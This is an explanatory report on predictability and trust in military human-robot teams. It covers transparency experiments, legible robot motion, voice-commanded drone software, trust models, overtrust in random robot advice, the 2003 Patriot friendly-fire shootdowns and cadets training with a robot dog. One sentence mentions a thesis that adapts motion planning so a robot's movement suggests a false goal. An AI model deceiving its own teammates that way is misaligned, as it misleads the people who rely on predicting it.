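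Their aim is calibrated trust, and they say they do not expect transparency to increase trust. The line about the ford, for example, should make the squad trust the robot less to reach the bridge. They cite a 2009 experiment by Neyedli and colleagues in which people relied on automation more appropriately when the display showed how reliable the automation was.

More information also means more to read, so Chen and colleagues recommend pictures where possible. On one proposed map, the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the job. An operator can then quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest one.

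Uncertainty is harder to display because people misread probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges instead of single numbers, which is why the scouting robot says "8 to 12 minutes". They also advise military designers to present the chance of success rather than failure, since people take bigger risks when they see a choice in terms of losses. That advice is awkward here because the squad most needs to hear about the possible failure at the ford.

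### The Autonomous Squad Member experiments

The Army tested the model in simulations of the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that travels with infantry. In the first experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 college students watched the robot's icon move across a map in six scenarios and answered questions about it along the way.

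The students were in three groups of 15. The first saw only the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications, shown in green, yellow or red. The second also saw zones that helped or threatened the robot, such as rough ground, likely shelling and radio jamming. The third saw all of this plus the robot's predicted state at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

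| | Status only | Plus reasons | Plus predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, on four questions all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Change in trust during the session (points) | −1.9 | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The groups with more information did much better on questions about hazards. They scored 79% and 81% when asked which type of hazard the robot had last gone through, while the first group scored 37%. But the first group's display did not show hazards, so Boyce and colleagues left those questions out when they compared all three groups.

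Trust rose only in the second group. The overall difference in trust was barely significant, no two groups differed reliably, and a second trust questionnaire showed no effect. Workload did not differ reliably between the groups either. Boyce and colleagues say the study is best treated as a pilot because the groups were so small.

When asked which part of the display they had found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icon, and none named the predictions or the markings for uncertainty. The robot had supplied level 3 information, but as far as we can tell the students hadn't used it.

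Later results were more favourable. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays and found that trust was higher and awareness best when the robot showed predicted outcomes as well as its plans and reasons. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people watched the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. Their awareness and trust were again higher with displays that gave more information. Neither paper found a difference in workload. The Army counts only three studies in the project, so these two papers may describe the same experiment.

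Workload did not rise, which is encouraging, but the participants were only watching a screen, and a soldier under fire may have less attention to spare. The increase in trust is harder to interpret because, under the model, more trust is good only if the robot's performance justifies it. Researchers need a robot that sometimes makes mistakes to test that.

### Explanations from a robot that makes mistakes

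The project's last study, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), used such a robot. Participants watched a simulated squad cross a training course while also looking out for targets. The soldiers in the squad always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood them and did the wrong thing. The robot always reported its action, its reason and the result it expected, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decision.

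After seeing the robot make an error, people rated it as less reliable and trusted it less, however much it had explained. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), their ratings of its reliability slowly recovered if it made no more mistakes, but their confidence in those ratings did not recover before the trials ended. Being less sure that they could judge the robot sounds a lot like finding it less predictable.

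Neither transparency nor reliability affected how well people spotted targets, how much they knew about the situation or how hard they felt they were working. More explanation increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

The study does not show that explanations are useless. Trust ought to fall when a robot turns out to be less reliable than people thought. Also, even the less transparent robot gave its reasons, so the study compared a fair amount of explanation with a bit more, not with none. A better test would be whether an explanation helps people catch an error before it matters. If the scouting robot reports that it is turning back because of a minefield, and the sergeant can see that the "mines" are cowpats, the explanation has helped her catch the error, even though she now thinks less of the robot.

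A student project by Nagy (2021), *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, tested predictability more directly. It compared software agents that shared what they knew about their world, what they were doing, both, or both with explanations. People found them about equally predictable. Whether people had a technical background or had used the software before made much more difference. The task was simple and the sample small, and Nagy recommends repeating the study with more people and a more complex world.

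### Movement as a message

A person can also learn a robot's goal from how it moves, without looking at a screen. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties of motion that roboticists had tended to treat as one but that can conflict. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, while legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

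Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe predictable motion mathematically. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means minimizing some quantity, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path to a known goal is then the one that minimizes that quantity.

For legibility, the observer reasons in the other direction, from the path to the goal. For each possible goal she considers how big a detour the robot would have made if it were going there:

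detour = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

If all the goals seemed equally likely at first, the probability of each is proportional to e^(−detour), so a goal that implies a larger detour is less likely. A path is legible if the true goal has a high probability along the way, especially early on.

Take a robot facing a wall ten metres away with two doors in it, one two metres to the left of straight ahead and the other two metres to the right. It is going to the right-hand door. It could drive straight there, or it could first swing out to a point three metres to the right and four metres forward. Either way, an officer watches it for the first five metres. If each metre adds one unit of cost, the formula gives this:

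| After five metres | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Detour if it is going to the left door | 0.71 m | 2.61 m |
| Detour if it is going to the right door | 0 m | 0.88 m |
| Probability of the right door | 67% | 85% |
| Length of the whole trip | 10.2 m | 11.1 m |

An officer who already knows the robot is going to the right-hand door will expect it to drive straight there and may wonder what is wrong if it swings out. The swing is more useful to an officer who doesn't know where the robot is going and has to keep out of its way, and it adds less than a metre to the route.

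Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects close together. More people tended to identify the right object early when the motion was legible. On average, people rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for how well it matched what they expected.

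Both effects were small, and the second did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A robot can hardly match people's expectations if they don't agree on what to expect. A unit could probably reduce this problem by having everyone watch the robot work before they go out with it.

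Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 320 recruits, bending the dot's path further made its goal clearer up to a point and then stopped helping. Another 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident about the goal when the path was most exaggerated than when it was moderately exaggerated, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. In some situations, any exaggeration would mislead people. If the wall had three doors and the robot was heading for the middle one, a swing to either side would point to the wrong door.

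Those experiments used slowed-down videos, but Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also had people do a physical task with a robot. The results suggested that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people trust the robot more and feel more comfortable with it. The thesis also adapts the method for deception, so that the robot's motion suggests the wrong goal. This would be useful against a sniper but dangerous for any teammate who had not been told.

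### Orders from people to robots

People have several ways to give a robot orders, and each fails in different conditions. Some of them can also carry messages back.

| Channel | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The person's hands and eyes are busy | It is noisy, or the team has to be quiet |
| Arm signals | The team has to be quiet, or the radio is down | It is dark or smoky, or the robot's camera is facing away |
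| Devices that vibrate or respond to touch | It is dark and the team has to be quiet | The message is more complicated than "stop" or "left" |
| Tablet | The order involves an exact place or route | The person can't look down, or the glow would give them away |

Speech has attracted the most money recently. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person direct a mixed group of robots in plain English. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions machines can carry out.

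Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* explains that voice control is attractive because most people talk faster than they type, and in combat they want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made it much easier for machines to handle plain text, but Breaking Defense reported that voice still lagged.

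Anthropic, one of the developers of these models, submitted a proposal to the contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google, another developer, submitted a successful proposal but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced in November that it had moved the programme forward.

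Neither the January announcement nor Breaking Defense's article says how often such software misunderstands an order, or how often it is allowed to. Even a high accuracy figure could mislead. If software hears 98% of words correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get every word of a 15-word order right only 74% of the time. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but hearing "Line Delta" instead of "Line Bravo" would not be.

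Software can also recognize every word of an order and still misinterpret it. One of the contest's sample orders is for the robots to hold position, save battery and wait, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify what the robots should do if one crosses. A human sentry would probably ask, or would know from the briefing. A language model might guess and produce a plan that looks complete.

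Soldiers traditionally check a spoken order by repeating it back. With a robot, this catches misheard words but not misunderstood ones, since a robot can repeat the word "threat" correctly while counting tractors as threats. The robot should instead state what it will do: "If any vehicle crosses Line Bravo, robots 2 and 3 will follow it." The commander can then say that she meant armed vehicles only. For routes, a map is quicker than words. Chen and colleagues describe an experimental control system called FLEX-IT that draws a proposed path as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it.

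Checks like these take time, and a commander who has to confirm every detail may save little effort over driving the robots herself. It seems sensible to require confirmation only for actions that involve force or are hard to undo. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said at the launch that the human must keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That covers the first two levels of the SAT model. For an order with an "unless" in it, the third level matters at least as much, because the commander has to know what will happen when the condition is met.

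A description of an operation can leave it unclear whether people or robots made a particular decision. Breaking Defense reports on a Pentagon video of a January 2026 experiment in which four drones attacked three simulated tanks. The narrator says that the leading drone will identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a human operator had picked the targets and left the details to the AI. A soldier who had heard only the narrator would have had the wrong idea of what the drones could do by themselves.

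### Noise, jamming and silence

Robots and people can tell each other what they are doing only if their messages get through. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems that distinguish military robots from civilian ones. An enemy can jam a radio link, a hill can block it, and a team may have to keep its radios off because transmitting would reveal its position.

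If a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, its video arrives two seconds late and a stop order takes another two seconds to reach it, it will travel six metres between something going wrong and the order arriving. A dropped link is worse if the tablet keeps showing the robot's last known position, because the operator may think she is still in control. According to Breaking Defense, the rules of the Pentagon contest require software that works when the connection comes and goes and that shows operators realistically what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". A simple way to show this would be to fade each robot's icon as its last message gets older.

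When a team can't exchange messages, it has to rely on what it agreed beforehand. Armies do this with people through mission command, since subordinates who know the purpose of an operation can keep acting when no further orders arrive. A robot can do something similar with a few fixed rules. If the scouting robot leaves the mill at 14:00 and a hill will soon block its radio, the squad might give it these:

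- If the link drops, carry on to the bridge and film it for five minutes.
- If the way is blocked, wait at the ford.
- Be back at the mill by 14:40, whatever happens.
- Do not cross the river.

The squad can now work out roughly where the robot is without hearing from it. Silence at 14:20 is normal, but if the robot is still silent and has not arrived by 14:45, it is stuck or destroyed. Without an agreement, the squad would learn little from either silence. Better still, the robot could warn the squad before it loses contact. The maps in Boyce's experiment marked areas of jamming and clear communication, and a soldier who can see that the route enters a jammed zone can settle the rules before the robot gets there.

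If a robot always drives back to its squad when it loses contact, someone with a jammer can send it back at will and follow it there. The squad could instead have it return to a spot some distance away, and change the spot each day.

Fixed rules, like plays, cover only the situations someone anticipated. If the bridge has collapsed, a human scout would probably look for another crossing. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon wants new software to adapt in roughly this way, revising its plan as new information comes in without freezing and asking a human what to do. Such a robot would be more useful when out of contact, but the squad would no longer know where it was, and at 14:45 they couldn't tell whether it was lost or had found another crossing. One compromise is to let the robot change its route and what it films, but not the area it stays in or the time it comes back.

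## What happens to trust when the robot fails?

Suppose the scouting robot has returned on time from every patrol, then one day comes back an hour late, and nobody knows why. The squad has to decide whether to rely on it tomorrow. People often let one failure like this outweigh many successes, and they can have good reasons to.

### A simple model

One way to model the squad's trust is as an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed next time:

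trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the evidence in the robot's favour and b is the evidence against it. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b, though these weights are only illustrative. The model is Bayesian, meaning it assumes that people start with a belief and revise it as evidence arrives.

| What happens | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The squad receives the robot | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
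| Six successes | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Twelve more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

The robot needs twelve successes to make up for one failure, partly because failures carry extra weight. But even if a failure added just 1 to b, trust would drop to 0.73 and the robot would need four successes to recover. A trusted robot has little evidence against it, so each failure makes a large difference. The number of successes needed is the weight of a failure multiplied by trust ÷ (1 − trust), using the level of trust before the failure. At a trust of 0.9, that comes to 27. A longer record makes the drop smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. With a = 80 and b = 20, one failure lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.78, but the robot still needs twelve successes to get back to 0.80.

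Failures can deserve more weight than successes because they are more informative. If five rooms in a hundred have someone in them, a robot that reports every room empty will be right 95 times, so a correct "empty" is weak evidence that it can find people. Missing a gunman also does far more harm than an uneventful search does good. But if people read the trust score as the robot's probability of success, the extra weight means the score stays too low. Under this model, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. It would be more accurate to count successes and failures equally, and consider the harm from failure separately when deciding whether to use the robot.

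The model also treats all failures alike. If the squad learns that the robot was late because the ford had flooded, it can rate its trust separately for floods and dry ground. Trust on dry ground then stays at 0.80, while trust during floods starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.29. An unexplained failure lowers trust in all conditions, so a squad that can predict when the robot will fail can keep trusting it the rest of the time.

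Models fitted to people's reports of trust show that some lose and gain it more quickly than others. Williams and colleagues had the 51 supervisors in their simulated search adjust a trust score in five-point steps as the robots did better or worse. They then grouped the supervisors by how well their trust carried over from moment to moment in good and bad spells. About a third were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8% were the reverse. The other 59% were roughly balanced on this measure, although even their fitted response to a bad spell was nearly three times as strong as to an equally good one.

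These groups are approximate. In the group that lost trust quickly, the fitted effect of performance is negative, which would mean that finding survivors faster made people trust the robots less. The model also uses the rate of finding survivors instead of counts of successes and failures, so we can't use it to judge whether 3 is a realistic weight.

### Two robots that stopped responding

Members of a newly formed team have no shared record to judge each other by, so they rely on swift trust, the provisional trust that strangers give each other because the job has to start. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) tested how well this trust survives a failure. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter at a former department store in Bristol. Each person searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks with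 two small wheeled robots, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag.

The person used a tablet to scan codes that stood for gas pipes. Safe pipes earned one point. Damaged pipes earned five, but the person had to call a robot over and wait while it inspected the pipe. When nobody called them, the robots followed a fixed route around the edge of the room. Two experimenters were secretly driving the robots, and no participant voiced any suspicion of this.

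For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls three minutes into the search. The tablet showed a warning about a possible communications problem. After that, whenever a participant called a robot, the tablet showed that it was unavailable. Three minutes later, a message on the tablet said that communications were back.

| | Robots always responded | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
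| Messages sent to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Pipes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Pipes inspected with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Length of the search | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

After the search, people who had experienced the outage trusted the robots less than the others did. Their ratings of the robots' integrity and of how far the robots acted as part of the team also changed for the worse compared with the other group's. Yet the number of joint inspections did not differ reliably between the groups, probably because people went back for the damaged pipes once the robots were responding again. They relied on the robots despite trusting them less because the task gave them no other way to earn those points.

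In interviews, people explained the same silence in different ways. Some thought the robots had more important work to do, while others found them rude or selfish. One participant first assumed there was a signal problem, but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. It was worse when a robot was close by and still did nothing. One person said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Another went back to "half trust" after the robots recovered, having learned that they could cut out for a long time.

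Better prediction would have prevented some of the harm. The robots moved quite regularly during the outage, but people did not know how long the outage would last or what the robots would do. If the tablet had displayed "No contact for three minutes; both robots will continue around the room", a person could have kept scanning and marked the damaged pipes for later. Instead, some people stood still and kept pressing the button. A warning would not have restored the link, though, and in a real gas leak, three minutes without help could be fatal even if the team had expected the delay.

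The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. They filled in the trust questionnaire only before and after the search, so the evidence that trust partly recovered comes from the interviews.

### Ways of repairing trust

Most of the people interviewed thought that a robot could repair trust by communicating properly or explaining what had gone wrong. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises research on trust repair, including a 2022 review by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, and reports that no method has proved better than the others. The last column of the table covers what a team could learn from each method about the robot's next job.

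| Method | Evidence | What it tells the team about next time |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Works better soon after the failure than later | Little, unless it comes with a reason |
| Explanation | Mixed results, and weaker after a severe failure | Which conditions to watch for, if it is correct |
| Promise | Inconsistent; researchers often test it together with an apology or explanation | What to expect, which the team can then check |
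| Restored performance | Trust rises as people watch the robot succeed | How well the robot works in the conditions they have seen |

Restored performance rebuilds trust slowly, as the US Army found with its error-prone squad robot, but it is the hardest of the four to fake. A correct explanation could save a team some of that time. If the scouting robot reports that it was late because its battery loses a third of its charge below freezing, the squad can keep using it on mild days without waiting for twelve good patrols. A promise to turn back at 40% charge would be even more useful, because the squad could check on the next cold day whether the robot kept it.

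An apology can increase trust without improving the robot. If a loose cable caused the failure and nobody has fixed it, a well-timed apology might persuade the squad to send the robot out again too soon. This would count as a success in studies that measure trust repair by how much trust rises. A better measure would be whether people then use the robot where it works and avoid using it where it doesn't.

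### Enough trust for the task

Much of this research treats lost trust as something to repair after each failure. Webb and Hunt propose aiming for enough trust for the task, which they call "satisficing" trust. The amount a team needs can change even when the robot has not failed. People may trust a slow robot enough to let it map an empty building by itself, but not enough to let it move among civilians.

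A team that trusts a robot too little for a task can try to build more trust, or it can change the task so that it needs less. Suppose a police team decides that a robot needs a trust score of 0.5 to map a building and 0.75 to declare a room empty. After the failure in the simple model, the robot's score is 0.62, so it can keep mapping while an officer checks the rooms, and the team doesn't have to restore the score to 0.80 first. Webb and Hunt also want teams to reduce trust when it is too high, for example by having the robot warn people that it may not be able to do a job.

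In one plan, the team agrees before a mission on when a person will take more control. During the mission, the robot estimates people's trust from signs such as how often they override it, how closely they watch it and how far away they stand. Afterwards, the team reviews whether its responses to changes in trust helped.

Taking more control is the most convincing part of the proposal, because it makes people safer even if the estimate of trust is wrong. The estimate is much less certain, since people override robots for reasons other than distrust. A robot that misread an override might start reassuring an officer when it should stop. One proposed sign of trust is how closely people and robots move in step. In the Bristol experiment, this matched changes in trust, but only for the robot each person had used more. Webb and Hunt present their plan as an outline and say that the evidence for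 such measures still needs work.

People can trust a robot enough to cooperate with it and still trust it too much. A team might, for example, follow a robot into a building where its sensors don't work. Trust therefore has to be calibrated to what the robot can do.

### Deferring to random advice

People can trust a machine too much even when they have no evidence that it works. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a drone operator who had to tell enemies from civilians. They saw eight images per trial, each for 650 milliseconds, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

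The robot's opinion was random. It had said in its introduction that it could process images but might make mistakes, and nobody learned during the task whether any answer was right. The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. The second was online and compared three virtual robots, ranging from a talking humanoid to a plain machine that showed its answers as text.

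| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their identification in 65% of disagreements with the plain machine and 68% with the humanoid. Having the robot in the room had no effect on people's choices. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. The online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They had no grounds for these ratings, but changing their answers was reasonable given what they believed.

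The only clue was that the robot disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot 90%, and their errors are independent, they should disagree in about a third of trials. But six or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one session in six, so even a careful participant could not have been sure that something was wrong.

People needed to know how often the robot was right. Anyone who knew that it was right only half the time, no better than chance, could have ignored it and kept their original accuracy. People could not have learned to predict when it would fail, because its advice was random.

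Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that researchers should repeat it with soldiers and police. People also seem more sceptical about moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But these were participants' own explanations, whereas Holbrook and colleagues recorded choices. People can be swayed without noticing it or wanting to say so.

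### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot crews had much more training than Holbrook's volunteers, but they too accepted a machine's misidentification of a target. Official and scholarly accounts show that the shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 happened in quite different ways.

The Tornado was coming in to land in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

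The system's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met that definition when it began to descend. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

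The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" but had little training in recognising false alarms. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, which required the crew's approval to fire. The crew approved the shot because they expected the machine to be right.

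Scharre argues that controlling an autonomous system requires predicting what it will do, including when it will fail, and correcting it in time. Better prediction might well have saved the Tornado. A crew who knew that a descending friendly aircraft could look like a missile would have had a reason to wait. The inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. A narrower definition or a working cockpit warning would have protected the Tornado without requiring the crew to take that risk.

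After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and studied the shootings for the Army. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, one of them fired.

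Other accounts say that the system misidentified the F/A-18 as a missile. According to Hawley, the system fired at a position where there was nothing. In this account, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it approached, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the nearby F/A-18. Scharre says it remains unclear why the missile hit the aircraft.

Better prediction of the system's behavior would almost certainly have prevented this death. Nobody could have foreseen the false track, but the launch followed a fixed rule that a ready launcher fires in automatic mode. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do. A display reading "READY WILL FIRE" might have been enough to prevent the launch. The standby procedure was supposed to give people more control, but it meant that a routine order to ready the launchers also made them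 fire.

In a third incident, two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, includes this incident and counts three cases of friendly fire in 12 engagements, whereas Hawley and Scharre count two in 11. The pilot needed to know that the radar was friendly, so predictability matters to people outside the team as well.

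These large shares come from a small number of engagements, and there were a great many chances for a mistake. Scharre notes that the coalition had 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, which could have given the batteries millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could then lead a battery to fire on one. A crew might see the system identify aircraft correctly for months without seeing the kind of error that would kill someone.

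### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the delay harmed no one. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines a US destroyer that is hit by enemy missiles before its crew can respond, because its automatic defences have been set to wait for human permission.

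Montgomery argues that people will trust such weapons only if they perceive the machine's actions as predictable, transparent and traceable. Perception isn't enough, as the Patriot crews show. Hawley says beliefs about the system's reliability were widespread but often wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was proud of the Patriot and came to trust its automatic mode, despite reports that it had nearly led to attacks on friendly aircraft. In the simple model, this amounts to adding the successes to *a* but leaving the near misses out of *b*.

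The Army also added more checks on decisions to fire. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question how the system has classified a target. For the Tornado, British commanders recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check of the equipment after each take-off.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems in both the system and the training. Hawley disagreed a year later, writing that training was not much longer and that operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. A general had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. Ding traces the problems further back, to a way of buying software that gave users little say until it was nearly finished.

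Hawley had described many of these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootings, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. The crews had not benefited from his warnings. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

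## What has happened when soldiers and pilots worked with robots?

Field exercises often don't go as planned either, but soldiers in them can leave the robot behind, which laboratory volunteers usually can't do. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had this choice when researchers brought Spot, a four-legged robot, into their summer training. Segars and Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how 357 cadets responded.

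### Cadets and a robot dog

About three quarters of the cadets had never trained with a robot. The researchers spent a couple of minutes explaining Spot's features, then let each platoon decide whether and how to use it. Many cadets rolled their eyes at the bright yellow machine. They also had reason to be cautious because instructors were grading the exercise. The exercise was part of a two-week course that tests how cadets lead under stress, according to West Point's *Cadets Conduct CLDT Converging AI with Small Unit Tactics*.

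Cadets could give Spot orders in ordinary speech. For example, they could tell it to crouch behind a tree or show them what was on the far side of a vehicle. Spot seemed to obey by itself, but a researcher was steering it by remote control. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz study, and the Bristol search for gas leaks worked the same way.

Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. A few never gave Spot an order and others kept it as a backup, but many came to rely on it. Spot was already near the objective when they arrived, so they sent it ahead to look around while they stayed out of sight. Later they had it lead the way, climb stairs and check rooms. One cadet said Spot had passed through an area with a trip mine, which "averted what would have otherwise been a casualty". Still, most cadets in the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end.

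Other platoons had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long hike through thick woods. Some of these cadets were keen at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. They soon found that it was loud enough to warn the enemy and slower than they were. It also hesitated on rough ground, "almost like a skittish dog", and they eventually abandoned it.

Segars and Rovira describe the attack as a case in which a few bad experiences wore away the cadets' trust. Leaving Spot behind may equally have been good judgement. After half an hour in the woods, the cadets could predict quite well that it would be slow and noisy, and they left it behind for that reason. This was hardly disuse, because Spot had little help to give on this hike.

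The two exercises differed in several ways, including the terrain, the length of the march and the need for silence, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. Segars and Rovira also write of "some" and "many" platoons without giving numbers.

### The person driving Spot

Having a trained researcher drive the robot makes it easier to compare platoons, because the robot behaved roughly the same way for each one. Real software might have misheard orders on some days and not on others. The study can therefore show whether young soldiers choose to use a robot that takes spoken orders, and what they ask it to do.

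Because a person interpreted the orders given to Spot, the study can't show how the platoons would react to an autonomous robot's mistakes. When a cadet says "crouch behind this tree", a person knows which tree she means and why she wants Spot behind it. Software might pick the wrong tree, or put Spot on the enemy's side of the right one. The platoons that came to rely on Spot were relying on a person's understanding of their orders, which probably made the robot easier to predict than any autonomous one the Army could have bought.

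The complaints from the attack are better evidence about real robots, because Spot itself was noisy and had short legs. But the operators may have caused some of its slowness, because they had to keep it six feet away from everyone for safety.

The operator may also not have been well hidden, since operators followed the squads through the exercise. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), which appears to come from the same project, examined trust in the person controlling Spot. People who trusted the operator more also trusted the robot more, relied on it more and were more willing to use it again. If the cadets knew that someone was controlling the robot, some of their apparent trust in it may have been trust in a skilled colleague. Believing that a human controls a robot can also make its intentions seem clearer, as it did for participants in an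 experiment described in Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI*.

The West Point project also published questionnaire results from 55 cadets whose squads had used Spot. They trusted it more if they found it likeable (a correlation of 0.50), intelligent (0.36) or safe (0.32). How humanlike or alive it seemed made no clear difference. The cadets answered after the exercise, so some may have liked Spot because it had just done well for them. The analysis did not separately measure how predictable they found Spot, so the role of predictability remains partly unclear even in the largest field study of its kind described here.

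### Training with your own robot

Many cadets found it too much to get to know Spot during a stressful exercise. Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine Corps major, had proposed a way around this problem in 2020. Under his plan, described in Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?*, each infantry Marine would receive a robot with a removable AI device and a game console. The device would start with roughly what a Marine learns at infantry school. The Marine would train it further in a virtual world, then plug it into the real robot for exercises and operations. Training a robot entirely in the real world can take hundreds of hours.

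*This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) is a proposal largely about predictability. It describes trust as a loop in which a person predicts what the robot will do, watches it, and corrects the prediction if it was wrong. A Marine who has taught a robot to check the left-hand corner first should know where it will look when it enters a room.

Researchers tested part of the idea on 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. One group played a game that supposedly trained the robot's software. The other played a game to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do. The real robot then scouted a courtyard and cleared a building while each Marine counted blocks on a screen, a stand-in for a squad leader's other work. The researchers recorded how often and how long each Marine looked at the robot's camera feed, and treated these glances as a sign of how much he trusted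 the robot.

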